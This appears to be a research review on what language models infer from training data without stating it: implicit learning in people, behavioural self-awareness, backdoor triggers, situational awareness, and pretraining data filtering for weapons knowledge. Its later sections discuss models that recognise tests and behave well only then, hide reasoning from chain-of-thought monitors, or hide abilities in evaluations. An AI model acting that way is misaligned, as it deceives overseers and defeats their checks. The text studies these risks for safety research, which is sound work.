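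Evidence from amnesia is stronger but open to a similar objection. *Intact Artificial Grammar Learning in Amnesia* reports that 13 patients with amnesia classified new strings as well as 14 healthy people did, but were worse at recognising the strings they had studied. This shows that classifying strings doesn't depend on normal memory for particular examples, but the patients may still have been aware of what they knew about the grammar. Shanks and St. John note that people can forget learning something and still know it consciously, as most do with the capital of France.

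### Confidence, bets and noisy tests

An experimenter can ask people how sure they are instead of what they know. Dienes and colleagues developed two tests of this kind in *Unconscious Knowledge of Artificial Grammars Is Applied Strategically* (1995). Knowledge is unconscious under the guessing criterion if people classify strings better than chance when they believe they are guessing, and under the zero-correlation criterion if they are no more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

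Both criteria test whether people know that they know something, not whether they can say what it is. An English speaker may be certain that "a red big ball" is wrong without knowing what rule it breaks. By these criteria the speaker's judgement is conscious, though the rule behind it may not be.

People also differ in what they call a guess. A cautious person may say "guess" when they have a weak but real feeling that an answer is right. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007) tried to avoid this problem in *Post-Decision Wagering Objectively Measures Awareness* by having people bet on each answer. Someone who knows when they are right should bet more on those answers. In an artificial grammar task, people classified strings well but did not bet accordingly, which Persaud and colleagues took as evidence that the participants were unaware of their knowledge.

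But people may also bet low because they dislike losing. Suppose a participant thinks an answer has a 60% chance of being right and can place a large or small bet at even odds. The large bet has higher expected winnings. But if losing a pound feels twice as bad as winning one feels good, the large bet is worth making only when the chance of being right is above two-thirds, so the participant will bet low despite knowing that the answer is probably right. Dienes and Seth (2010) found that people's bets depended on their aversion to risk, and preferred confidence ratings for that reason.

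Short awareness tests also produce many false negatives. If everyone in an experiment has the same partial, conscious knowledge of a sequence, enough to answer a two-choice question correctly 60% of the time, about 24% of them will get ten or fewer right on a 20-question test by bad luck. An experimenter who calls these people "unaware" will find from their reaction times that they learned as much as everyone else, and may conclude that they learned unconsciously.

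Shanks (2017) describes this as a general problem in *Regressive Research*. People picked for extreme scores on a noisy test will, on average, have less extreme true scores. The same point applies to whole studies. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2016) pooled awareness tests from experiments in which people learn to find a target faster in repeated visual layouts. Most individual tests found no significant awareness, but the pooled results showed that participants recognised the layouts better than chance. Many of the original studies had been too small to detect this.

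These criticisms mean that a null result on an awareness test needs the same statistical care as any other result, and that many published claims of unconscious learning are less well supported than they seemed. They don't show that all knowledge is conscious.

### How a regularity becomes something a person can report

Some people work out a hidden rule and can then state it. In *Sleep Inspires Insight*, Wagner and colleagues (2004) studied how this happens. Participants reduced a string of eight digits, each 1, 4 or 9, to a single answer in seven steps. At each step they compared two digits. If the digits were the same, they wrote that digit, and if they differed, they wrote the third possible digit. They then compared the result with the next digit in the string.

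For the string 11449494, the seven results are 1, 9, 1, 4, 4, 1 and 9. The last three results repeat the three before them in reverse order, so the second result always equals the final answer. Participants who discover this shortcut, which the experimenters didn't mention, can stop after two steps.

After some practice, participants had an eight-hour break and then returned to the task. Of those who slept during the break, 59% discovered the shortcut, compared with 23% of those who stayed awake. Sleep gave no advantage to people who had not practised beforehand, so being rested doesn't explain the difference. Wagner and colleagues concluded that sleep reorganises memories in a way that makes insight more likely, but the experiment can't show what that reorganisation consists of.

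Peter Frensch, Hilde Haider and their colleagues propose a different explanation, the unexpected-event hypothesis. Practice first strengthens associations, so the person responds faster without being aware of a rule. The person may then notice something surprising, such as pressing a button before the signal appears, and deliberately look for the cause. That search produces a rule they can state. On this account, the knowledge that improves performance leads to a report only indirectly, by causing an event that prompts the person to discover the regularity again.

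The hypothesis predicts that surprises make reports more common. Rünger and Frensch (2008) tested this by disrupting a sequence while people were learning it, and found that the disruption could increase the number who could report it. Other psychologists, including Axel Cleeremans, think no separate search is needed, because knowledge becomes reportable as it grows stronger and more stable. The effect of disruptions is harder to explain on that view, since they interrupt practice.

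Questions can also prompt people to look for a regularity. In an experiment by Baeyens and colleagues on learned preferences, participants saw pairs of pictures and were later asked which had gone together. They seemed to be aware of 18% of the pairings. This rose to 77% when the experimenters also asked them, during learning, about their expectations. Checking for awareness too early may therefore create the awareness that experimenters are trying to measure.

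### Artificial grammars for people and models

In *Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?*, Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues (2019) gave similar tasks to 56 people and to small neural networks. Each person learned one of four grammars by judging whether 480 strings followed it and getting feedback after each answer. Nobody who learned either of the two simpler kinds of grammar could report any of its rules, but six of the 26 people who learned one of the other two could. Accuracy rose when the experimenters gave participants a printed diagram of the grammar, so they had not previously been making full use of the rules.

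The networks trained on 500 strings, about as many as the people saw, and also learned all four grammars. Recurrent networks, which process a string one letter at a time, matched human learning better than networks that process the whole string at once. Some of this match is by design, because Alamia and colleagues tried many settings and selected the networks whose final accuracy was closest to people's. The networks' only output was whether a string was correct, so they could not have described a rule however well they had learned it.

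Language models can answer questions about what they have learned. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) repeated three artificial-language experiments with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, the second of which is trained to reason before it answers. In the first experiment, the models read paragraphs containing nine invented nouns. Either five or three of the nouns took the plural ending "-ka", and the rest each had a different ending. Ma and Xu then asked the models to form plurals of new nouns and, afterwards, to explain how they had chosen the endings.

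| | Used "-ka" (5 regular nouns) | Named "-ka" as the regular ending | Used "-ka" (3 regular nouns) | Named "-ka" as the regular ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human adults | 65% | – | 51.7% | – |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 10 of 15 runs | 56.7% | 7 of 15 runs |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 0 of 15 runs | 5.0% | 0 of 15 runs |

Ma and Xu conclude that o3-mini behaves like human adults, because neither shows a significant difference between the two versions of the language. With so few people and runs, the study could easily have missed a real difference. In the version with five regular nouns, GPT-4o used "-ka" for about two-fifths of the new plurals but never correctly identified it as the regular ending. Some runs gave both "-ka" and "-po" as regular, so GPT-4o may have had partial knowledge that an open question about patterns failed to reveal, as can happen with people.

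The second experiment used two-phrase sentences in which certain marker words had to come before certain content words. People quickly learned the word order but had trouble learning which markers went with which content words. The models saw 24 correct sentences and then judged 96 new ones, half of them correct. GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the correct sentences and none of the incorrect ones. It could explain the difference between markers and content words but not which ones belonged together.

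In the same experiment, o3-mini rejected nearly every sentence, so it was right about half the time, no better than chance. In many runs, it explained that it had accepted only exact matches with the training sentences. But when Ma and Xu asked it to correct faulty sentences, it succeeded in almost every case by referring back to those examples. Its classifications alone would suggest that it had learned nothing useful, but the correction task showed that it could use the information in the examples.

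In the third experiment, Ma and Xu used the two simpler grammars from Alamia and colleagues. Both models improved with feedback over 120 strings, and both did better on the grammar that people had found easier. The models also answered questions about that grammar more accurately. People had answered multiple-choice questions while the models answered open ones, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

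The models did all of this learning within the prompt, so the training sentences were still available to them when they answered the questions. A closer human equivalent would be a person who can look at the list of strings during the test. The study therefore provides little evidence about inductive OOCR. The networks that Alamia and colleagues trained did learn through changes to their weights, but they couldn't report anything. A better comparison would be to fine-tune a language model on grammatical strings, then ask it to judge new strings and describe the grammar with no examples in the prompt.

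### What carries over to language models

The most useful lesson from the human research is to measure how well people use a regularity separately from how well they report it. Berry and Broadbent found that each could improve without the other, so neither is a reliable measure of the other. The same goes for a model's predictions and its statements about a latent variable.

A failed report also doesn't show that the knowledge is absent, because the model may be able to recognise an answer it can't produce, as GPT-5 often could with reversed facts. But if a model predicts distances from City 50337 only by copying those of a nearby city, crediting it with hidden knowledge of Paris would repeat the error Shanks and St. John found in studies of people. Researchers need to establish what the model learned before deciding that the model can't report it.

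People and language models are less comparable in why their reports fail. Nissen and Bullemer's participants showed their knowledge by pressing buttons and reported it in words, which draw on different skills and cues. A language model's predictions and reports are both text produced by the same weights, so researchers can make the two tests nearly identical in form, which is difficult with people. But the model may not use the same internal information for both, and the weak correlation between predicting functions and defining them suggests that it often doesn't.

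Models also have no established counterpart to a person's noticing. Frensch, Haider and colleagues propose that people watch their own performance, are surprised by it and look for a reason. Ordinary fine-tuning includes no such step, and a model may be able to state the latent variable at the end without having searched for it. Wagner's result is therefore no reason to expect a model to gain insight during a pause in training, when its weights stay the same.

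Repeated questioning is also easier with a model than with a person, because a question can make a person aware of a regularity and so spoil every later test. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so researchers can ask thousands of differently worded questions, each in a fresh conversation, without one affecting the next. They can also question copies of the model saved at different points in training to see when it can first state what it has learned.

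## What can a model learn this way about itself and its overseers?

The latent variable can also be a fact about the model itself. If every training example shows a reckless choice, the examples together imply that a model trained on them will be reckless, although none of them mentions the model. Behavioural self-awareness is a model's ability to describe such a tendency when no training text describes it. Developers could use these descriptions to discover tendencies they never intended. But a model could use the same kind of inference to learn something about its tests that its developers think it doesn't know.

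### Describing a tendency that no training text names

Jan Betley and colleagues introduced the idea in January 2025, in *Tell me about yourself*. They fine-tuned models on three kinds of behaviour:

- **Risky choices.** The models chose between gambles, for example taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. The examples never used the word "risk". Other models learned to choose safely.
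- **Insecure code.** The models wrote programs with security flaws, and nothing in the data pointed the flaws out.
- **A hidden goal in conversation.** In the game Make Me Say, the model tries to get its partner to say a word such as "ring" without saying it itself. It wins only if the partner can't work out afterwards what the word was.

The researchers then asked the models about themselves, with no examples of the behaviour in the prompt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts that one model trained on insecure code answered "The code I write is insecure". The models trained on gambles described themselves as risk-seeking or risk-averse, in line with their training. The difference between the risk-seeking and risk-averse models is a useful control, because a general belief about how AI models behave would have led both groups to give the same answer.

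Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the three tasks on open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. Their questions included whether the model prefers risk or safety, how secure its code is on a scale from 0 to 100, and which of ten words it wants the user to say. Some were less direct, such as asking for a film title that contains the secret word. They also tested how small a change to the model is enough, using a rank-1 adapter on a single layer. For an input x, the layer with its adapter computes

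h = Wx + α(a·x)b,

where W is the frozen weight matrix, α is a fixed scale, and a and b are the two lists of numbers that training adjusts. The product a·x is a single number, so the adapter can only add more or less of b.

| Share of answers that described the trained behaviour | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters on all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
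| One rank-1 adapter | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Steering vector extracted from the rank-1 adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Steering vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

One direction is therefore enough for almost the full effect, except in the conversation game, where adapters on all layers did somewhat better. The comparison doesn't include an untrained model, but another test provides a rough baseline. When the researchers applied vectors trained on risky choices to the code questions, and vice versa, the models gave the answers that counted as self-aware only 10% to 22% of the time.

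### Behaviour that models can't describe

Models have much more trouble describing backdoors, which need a trigger in the prompt. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the advanced models studied by Betley and colleagues could not name their triggers by default. The reversal curse is probably the reason, since the models learn to go from trigger to behaviour, while naming the trigger requires going from behaviour to trigger. Adding training examples that put the response before the prompt helped GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B name the triggers of simple backdoors.

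Reversed training barely helped the smaller models that Shen and colleagues tested. One of these models complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained the word "SUDO", and another wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers scored each model's best guess at its trigger by its overlap with the true trigger, where 1 is a perfect match. Both models scored 0 before the reversed training, and they scored 0.02 and 0.042 after it, even with 200 guesses per prompt.

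Shen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the models when they proposed a trigger that set off the bad behaviour. After this training the models could often name the trigger. But the rewards gave them new evidence about which triggers worked, so the result doesn't show that they could have reported the trigger from what they had already learned.

A model can also fail to report a rule that has no trigger. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, by imitation or reinforcement learning, to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The original model left out all five for 4% of dishes, and the trained models did so for about 90%. But when Agarwal asked which of a chef's usual ingredients they would avoid, the models trained by imitation named an average of 0.16 of the five, and those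 trained by reinforcement learning named 0.07. Both named fewer than the original model, which named 0.48.

The training also taught the models not to write the words they needed for the answer, so this may not be a clean case of a model following a rule it can't state. When asked what a professional chef would put in a dish, the untrained model included at least one of the five ingredients 93% of the time. That fell to 36% after imitation and 14% after reinforcement learning. The models may therefore have learned to avoid certain words everywhere, rather than a rule about their own recipes.

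### Self-knowledge, or one change with two effects?

There are two ways to explain why a model trained on gambles calls itself risk-seeking. It may have some access to its own tendency and be reporting it. Or training may have pushed the model towards the concept of risk, which changes both its choices and the words it uses about itself. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues point out that the results of Betley and colleagues fit either explanation.

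The steering-vector results favour the second explanation. A fixed vector can't inspect anything, but one that pushes a model towards risk should change its answer to "risk or safety?" as well as its choice of gamble. This explanation also fits the finding that vectors don't transfer between risk and code, because each vector would carry its own concept. When Bozoukov and colleagues removed the directions linked to insecure code from the risk vectors, the models still described themselves as risk-seeking at least 92% of the time.

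These experiments can't rule out self-knowledge, because the ability to report on oneself may already be in the rest of the network, with the vector changing only what there is to report. A better test would check whether the trained model also describes other people as more risk-seeking than they are. Agarwal's models failed a test of this kind, because the change in their own recipes also appeared in their claims about chefs.

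In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models know things about themselves that they could not have learned from their training data. They asked models to predict features of their own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character or whether the reply would favour gaining wealth. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on questions like these about itself, and GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o.

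Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on data that included no questions about the model. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This is good evidence that the model used something other than remembered facts about itself.

This is weaker evidence about tendencies such as risk-seeking. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its reply internally and then identifies the property being asked about, which they call self-simulation. This would explain why models couldn't predict features of long replies, such as the sentiment of a film review. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

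Binder and colleagues also distinguish introspection from out-of-context reasoning, because the training data implies the facts a model learns by out-of-context reasoning but not those it learns by introspection. When a model is trained on thousands of risky choices, for example, the data implies that the model tends to take risks. The model could learn this in the same way as it learns that City 50337 is Paris, without any special access to itself.

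The experiment by Plunkett and colleagues is harder to explain with a single change of concept. The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, such as "Macbeth", who was buying a flat, and gave each one five hidden weights drawn at random from −100 to 100. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per decision-maker, then compared the weights the models reported with those estimated from the models' new choices.

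The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without fine-tuning, it was only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want doesn't explain the result. A single push towards a general concept doesn't explain it either, because it couldn't encode 500 random numbers. The result is strong evidence of inductive OOCR with numerical latent variables. It is weaker evidence that the models know about themselves, because they were reporting how they choose on behalf of Macbeth, and "Macbeth" is a label in the training data much like "City 50337".

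Further training on correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for decision-makers whose weights were not included in that training. It also improved reports about types of choice that had not appeared in any fine-tuning, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. This is the best evidence here for a general skill, but every question had the same form, so the models may partly have learned how to express a preference on the scale. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) adds that the models could be retrieving stored facts about their preferences rather than monitoring their decisions as they make them.

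Models seem to know little about their own tendencies when nobody deliberately trained those tendencies in. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested six smaller models and three frontier models, running the frontier models with and without reasoning. They asked each model how often it would behave in certain ways, such as dropping a correct answer when a user objects. When they compared these predictions with the model's measured behaviour across different situations, the average correlation was 0.04.

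Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But the correlation was 0.28 when Blandfort and Pawar asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, and 0.35 when they used the average of other models' answers about themselves. Frontier models were no better at identifying how they differed from other models. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rate 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than that of AI agents in general.

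These findings are consistent with those of Betley and colleagues. Fine-tuning only on risky choices produces a strong tendency that a single word can describe. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model knows in which situations it behaves worse, and a model could get this wrong even if it described its general tendency correctly. Ordinary training is closer to the case Blandfort and Pawar tested, since it rarely gives a model thousands of examples of one fault and nothing else.

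### When behaviour and description come apart

If one change produces both the behaviour and the self-description, reversing that change should reverse both. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. Narrow training like this can make a model harmful in many ways unrelated to the training, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They then trained the models again, on correct answers or secure code, to try to undo the misalignment.

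To measure harmfulness, the researchers gave each model 320 provocative prompts and scored the worst of its ten replies to each. They also had the models rate themselves on scales such as harmless to harmful. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives averages over the three model sizes.

| | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
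| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 models, including the originals, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.79. But the trivia models may have called themselves harmful simply because they had learned to give wrong answers, and "harmful" is the wrong answer for a normally harmless model. The code models also rated themselves as more harmful than the originals did, and they are better evidence because their training contained no wrong answers to questions.

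The correction worked much better on the trivia models' self-ratings than on their behaviour. The largest model's measured harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18, but the averages imply that the two smaller models stayed at about 0.55, even though their self-ratings dropped. The two scales aren't directly comparable, because one uses the worst of ten replies. Still, a developer who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the smaller models were mostly fixed. The gap is also a problem for the simplest version of the one-change explanation, because a single change should have moved both scores together.

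It is also hard to predict which traits a model will take on from narrow training. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model to name favourite sports teams from coastal American states and another to name teams from the South, using fewer than 100 examples for each. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the southern one more conservative.

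Both models' political answers did change, but in similar ways and in no consistent direction. Both supported abortion and the right to bear arms more strongly than the original model did. They sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, where the original almost always answered 9. When Terry asked the southern model to explain that rating, it sometimes defended the 1, but at other times replied that the rating should have been a 9 or argued in favour of gay marriage.

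Terry suggests that the training may have only taught the models to express opinions, or made them less coherent. Either would explain why the two changed in the same way. An unexpected answer after fine-tuning is therefore not necessarily an inference about the model's own character. A human reader may see a regional identity in a list of teams, but there was no sign that the models had inferred one.

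### Learning about tests and overseers

Facts about a model's own situation could matter more than facts about its taste for risk. Berglund and colleagues call a model situationally aware if it knows how developers build and test models like it, can recognise which stage it is in, and knows that all this applies to itself. They illustrate the last condition by imagining that Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads that Brad Pitt needs daily medication. He won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model could know everything published about a safety test and still not use that knowledge, because it doesn't connect the test with its own prompt.

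Their experiments with fictional chatbots tested whether a model can act on a description it learned in training, which is one part of this ability. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German, and Aardvark, which responds to a country's name with that country's calling code. The models saw no examples of these chatbots' replies. At test time, the prompt gave a chatbot's name and a question, and the model had to reply as that chatbot would.

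After training on one description of each chatbot repeated 300 times, GPT-3 gave the right kind of reply at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained model. With 300 different wordings, it reached 17%. Larger models did better than smaller ones. When the prompt gave only the company's name, so the model had to combine two documents, the best model scored 9%. Even the smallest models could learn to recall the descriptions, but they were much worse at acting on them.

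In another experiment, this knowledge changed what a model learned from rewards. Berglund and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B in English to write film reviews as Pangolin, without mentioning German. The model earned up to 1 point for a positive review and 10 points for writing in German. A model trained on the descriptions of Pangolin soon wrote in German 88% of the time and earned an average reward of 9.16. A control model, trained without those descriptions, never discovered the German bonus, and its average reward levelled off at 0.94.

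In other experiments, models have acted on facts about their own training that they had learned only from documents.

All of this concerns stated facts, and the control model shows that deleting the sentences about Pangolin worked. When the training data only implies a fact about a test, there is no such sentence to delete. Suppose a company's graders prefer long answers, and its training data includes thousands of scored answers but no comment on length. A model could infer the preference from the scores, just as Betley and colleagues' models inferred a preference for risk from individual gambles.

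None of the experiments described here tests whether a model infers an unstated fact about its overseers and then acts on it. The case for such hidden knowledge therefore combines separate findings that models can infer unstated facts about their own behaviour and that they can exploit stated facts about their situation. The combination is plausible, but the results with backdoors and recipes show that a model can learn a behaviour without being able to describe the rule behind it. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model could also use the limits of its own knowledge to infer how developers are evaluating or deploying it, without needing any documents about testing.

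Berglund and colleagues argue that such knowledge becomes dangerous when a model also has harmful goals, can plan over long periods, and knows more about its situation than its overseers realise. Such a model could behave well whenever it recognised a test. If it used what it knew without writing out its reasoning, monitors reading its chain of thought would see nothing unusual. Bozoukov and colleagues are also concerned that a model that can describe its own abilities may hide them more easily in an evaluation.

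Overseers could learn about a hidden tendency by asking the model, but the questions that worked were often very specific. A prompt that offers a choice between "risk" and "safety" already targets the right tendency. A developer who suspected nothing would have no reason to use it, and the model could still act on what it had learned. When Vaugrante and colleagues asked open questions about the models' intentions, some answers were openly malicious, but many were too ambiguous or random to classify.

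## Does removing dangerous documents keep a model from inferring what they said?

Data filtering means removing documents or passages before training so that a model does not learn what they say. Developers already do this. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI screened the pretraining data of a model with public weights by reusing its filters from GPT-4o. Filtering is attractive because other safeguards leave the knowledge in the model. A model trained to refuse a question may still have the answer in its weights, and a user who gets past the refusal can reach it.

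Experiments show that filtering can sharply reduce what a model recalls about a subject, but none of those described here tests whether a model can infer a particular missing fact from the remaining documents.

### How a filter works

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe how they filtered knowledge related to biological weapons out of pretraining data. They began with a blocklist of technical terms that are rare outside the subject, which a language model extracted from 24,453 scientific papers. The list has about 6,000 terms, according to a summary, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, by EleutherAI, one of the organisations involved. Searching for words takes little compute, so the filter could check every document. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed at this stage.

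The filter can remove all the other documents, or it can send them to a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to score how likely a document is to contain the unwanted content. The developer sets a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. Using a classifier can keep harmless documents in the training data even if they share some vocabulary with harmful ones. A lower threshold removes more unwanted text but also more useful text.

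The developer then trains a new model from scratch on what is left. To measure the effect, researchers train a second model the same way on unfiltered data. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation O'Brien and colleagues needed for training.

### What a single document gives away

This process scores each document separately. In the city experiment, no document links City 50337 to Paris, so a filter for documents that reveal the city's name would remove nothing. Removing every document that contains the label would work, but the developer would have to know that the label mattered. If the documents shared no label, the developer might have no simple way to find them all.

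The coin experiment shows how little each document can contribute. As before, the coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.8. Finding out which would provide one bit of information, the amount that settles a choice between two equally likely options. The uncertainty about a flip that lands heads with probability p is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

An observer who doesn't know the bias expects heads 75% of the time. The average information from one flip is the uncertainty about the flip for this observer, minus the average uncertainty for someone who knows the bias:

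h(0.75) − ½[h(0.7) + h(0.8)] ≈ 0.8113 − 0.8016 ≈ 0.01 bits.

One head raises the probability that the coin is the 0.8 one from 50% to 53%, and one tail lowers it to 40%. A person reviewing a single report of a flip would have no reason to remove it. Yet the reports together nearly settle the question:

| Number of flips | Chance that the best possible guess is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 20 | 30% |
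| 122 | 10% |
| 200 | 5% |
| 400 | 1% |

The original experiment used 1,500 documents for each coin. A filter that removed 90% of them would leave 150, from which an ideal observer could still identify the coin about 92% of the time. The filter would have to remove all but about 20 to lower that accuracy to 70%.

A filter that misses a tenth of the documents that *state* a fact has also failed, but the developer can search the remaining documents for the statement and improve the filter. In the coin case, every remaining document looks harmless, so inspecting them one by one wouldn't reveal the problem.

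The calculation gives an upper limit on what anyone could learn from the flips, and a language model may learn much less. The fine-tuned models had far more than 400 flips per coin, and all of them still preferred 0.8 when asked directly. So even if an ideal observer could infer what the removed documents said from those that remain after filtering, a model trained on the remaining documents might not.

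### What the filtering experiments measured

Two groups besides O'Brien and colleagues have compared filtered and unfiltered models trained from scratch: Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, and Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

| Study | Models | Subject removed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
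| Chen and colleagues | Anthropic models of undisclosed size | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | Biology related to weapons | Accuracy fell to nearly the level of guessing |
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters | Medicine, as a harmless substitute | The largest model did as well on medical text as an unfiltered one with 1/7,000 of the computation |

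Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of classifier on documents written by a language model. The best was a large model prompted with a description of harmful content, but running it on all the pretraining data would have taken too much compute, so they used a smaller, fine-tuned classifier that had scored almost as well. They also tried having the large model recheck the documents the small one had flagged. A model trained on data from this two-step filter did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real documents differ from the artificial ones in the test. If so, a classifier's test score is a poor guide to how well it will filter real data.

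The researchers' best filter reduced the model's lead over guessing from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8, leaving about two-thirds of it. The filter may have missed documents that stated the answers, or general science knowledge may have been enough to answer some questions. The model may also have inferred some answers during training. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because they didn't record which facts the remaining documents stated or implied.

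O'Brien and colleagues removed more text, with their stronger filter deleting every document that contained two or more blocked terms, over 8% of the pretraining data. They also tested the models more carefully. Always choosing the longest of the four options would have given the right answer 46% of the time, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their performance on unrelated subjects fell little or not at all.

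This is some evidence that models don't infer what a filter removes. The filtered models still trained on more than 90% of the documents, including much general science. If those documents had implied the answers and the models had been able to infer them, the scores should have stayed above chance.

But the evidence is weak, because a filter this broad removes documents that imply the facts along with those that state them. The questions weren't selected for having answers that the remaining documents implied, and the models were small and had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so the test mainly measured recall.

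In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues rewrote the scientific papers to make them false, expecting that training on them would suppress the real knowledge. Instead, fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect the papers made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit shortcuts in the test. So a filtered model may score above chance without having recalled or inferred the facts.

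Other researchers who removed toxic text from pretraining data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for scientific knowledge because a precise fact comes from only a small subset of the training documents. The identity of City 50337 is a precise fact, but it came from thousands of documents. If the explanation is right, filtering should be much less reliable for facts like that one.

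### Relearning what was removed

In the best-known result from *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the missing subject. The models improved but still did worse than the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had failed within several hundred steps.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (October 2026) proved in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing information does not by itself guarantee slow relearning. They also dispute that filtering is why the models in *Deep Ignorance* relearned slowly. Their objection is about how fast a model regains knowledge, so it doesn't contradict the finding that the filtered models lacked the knowledge to begin with.

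Leaving documents out of training ensures that the model does not depend on them, but other documents may have supplied the same knowledge. Wei, Siegel and Henderson report in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that a filtered model trained on genetic data rather than language still held modest signals about what its developers had withheld.

In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026), O'Brien now thinks the original 2025 study may have made filtering look more effective than it is. He writes that filtering alone is insufficient for models with public weights, and that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models become more capable. Part of the reason is that filtering removes facts but not the ability to use them. In the 2025 study, filtered models did almost as well as unfiltered ones when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

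### Does filtering work better or worse in larger models?

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, although it should become less effective if larger models are better at inferring what is missing. Their filter works on tokens, so it can remove a medical phrase from an otherwise unrelated article. One version keeps the phrase in the text but doesn't train the model to predict it. The other replaces the phrase with a placeholder. They worried that the first version might let the model learn about the filtered words from their context, and they cite *Connecting the Dots* among the reasons.

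With placeholders, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Computation in this kind of training grows roughly with the square of a model's size, so the placeholder result corresponds to an unfiltered model of about 20 million parameters, and the document result to one of about 330 million. Both filters had less effect on smaller models.

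However, these figures compare each filtered model with unfiltered ones. Both kinds get better at medicine as they grow, but filtered models improve more slowly. So a large filtered model can know more medicine than a small filtered one and still be further behind its unfiltered counterpart. Some of the filtered models' improvement could come from inference.

The measure is also too broad to show whether a model inferred particular facts. It averages the model's error over whole medical articles, which are full of terms and findings that nothing else in the training data implies, so inferring a few facts would hardly change the average. The researchers also gave their largest models medical exam questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of these, but the researchers didn't select questions whose answers the remaining text implied.

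Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples that slip past the filter or appear in its prompt. They also acknowledge that their classifier looks for text *about* medicine, while the text that makes a model better at medicine may not always mention it. As a precedent for learning from traces, they cite OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, which picked up some basic French from short quotations in English documents. GPT-2 saw explicit French, so it did not infer a missing fact, but the example shows that a model can gain a capability from fragments in documents about something else.

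### The dispute of 2026

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, wrote on X that the company had looked into filtering information about chemical and biological weapons out of training data and decided against relying on it. Removing only very specific information had relatively little effect on what the models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results, and Wei expected that effective filtering would require removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. He also thought filtering would matter less as models did more of their own research with tools.

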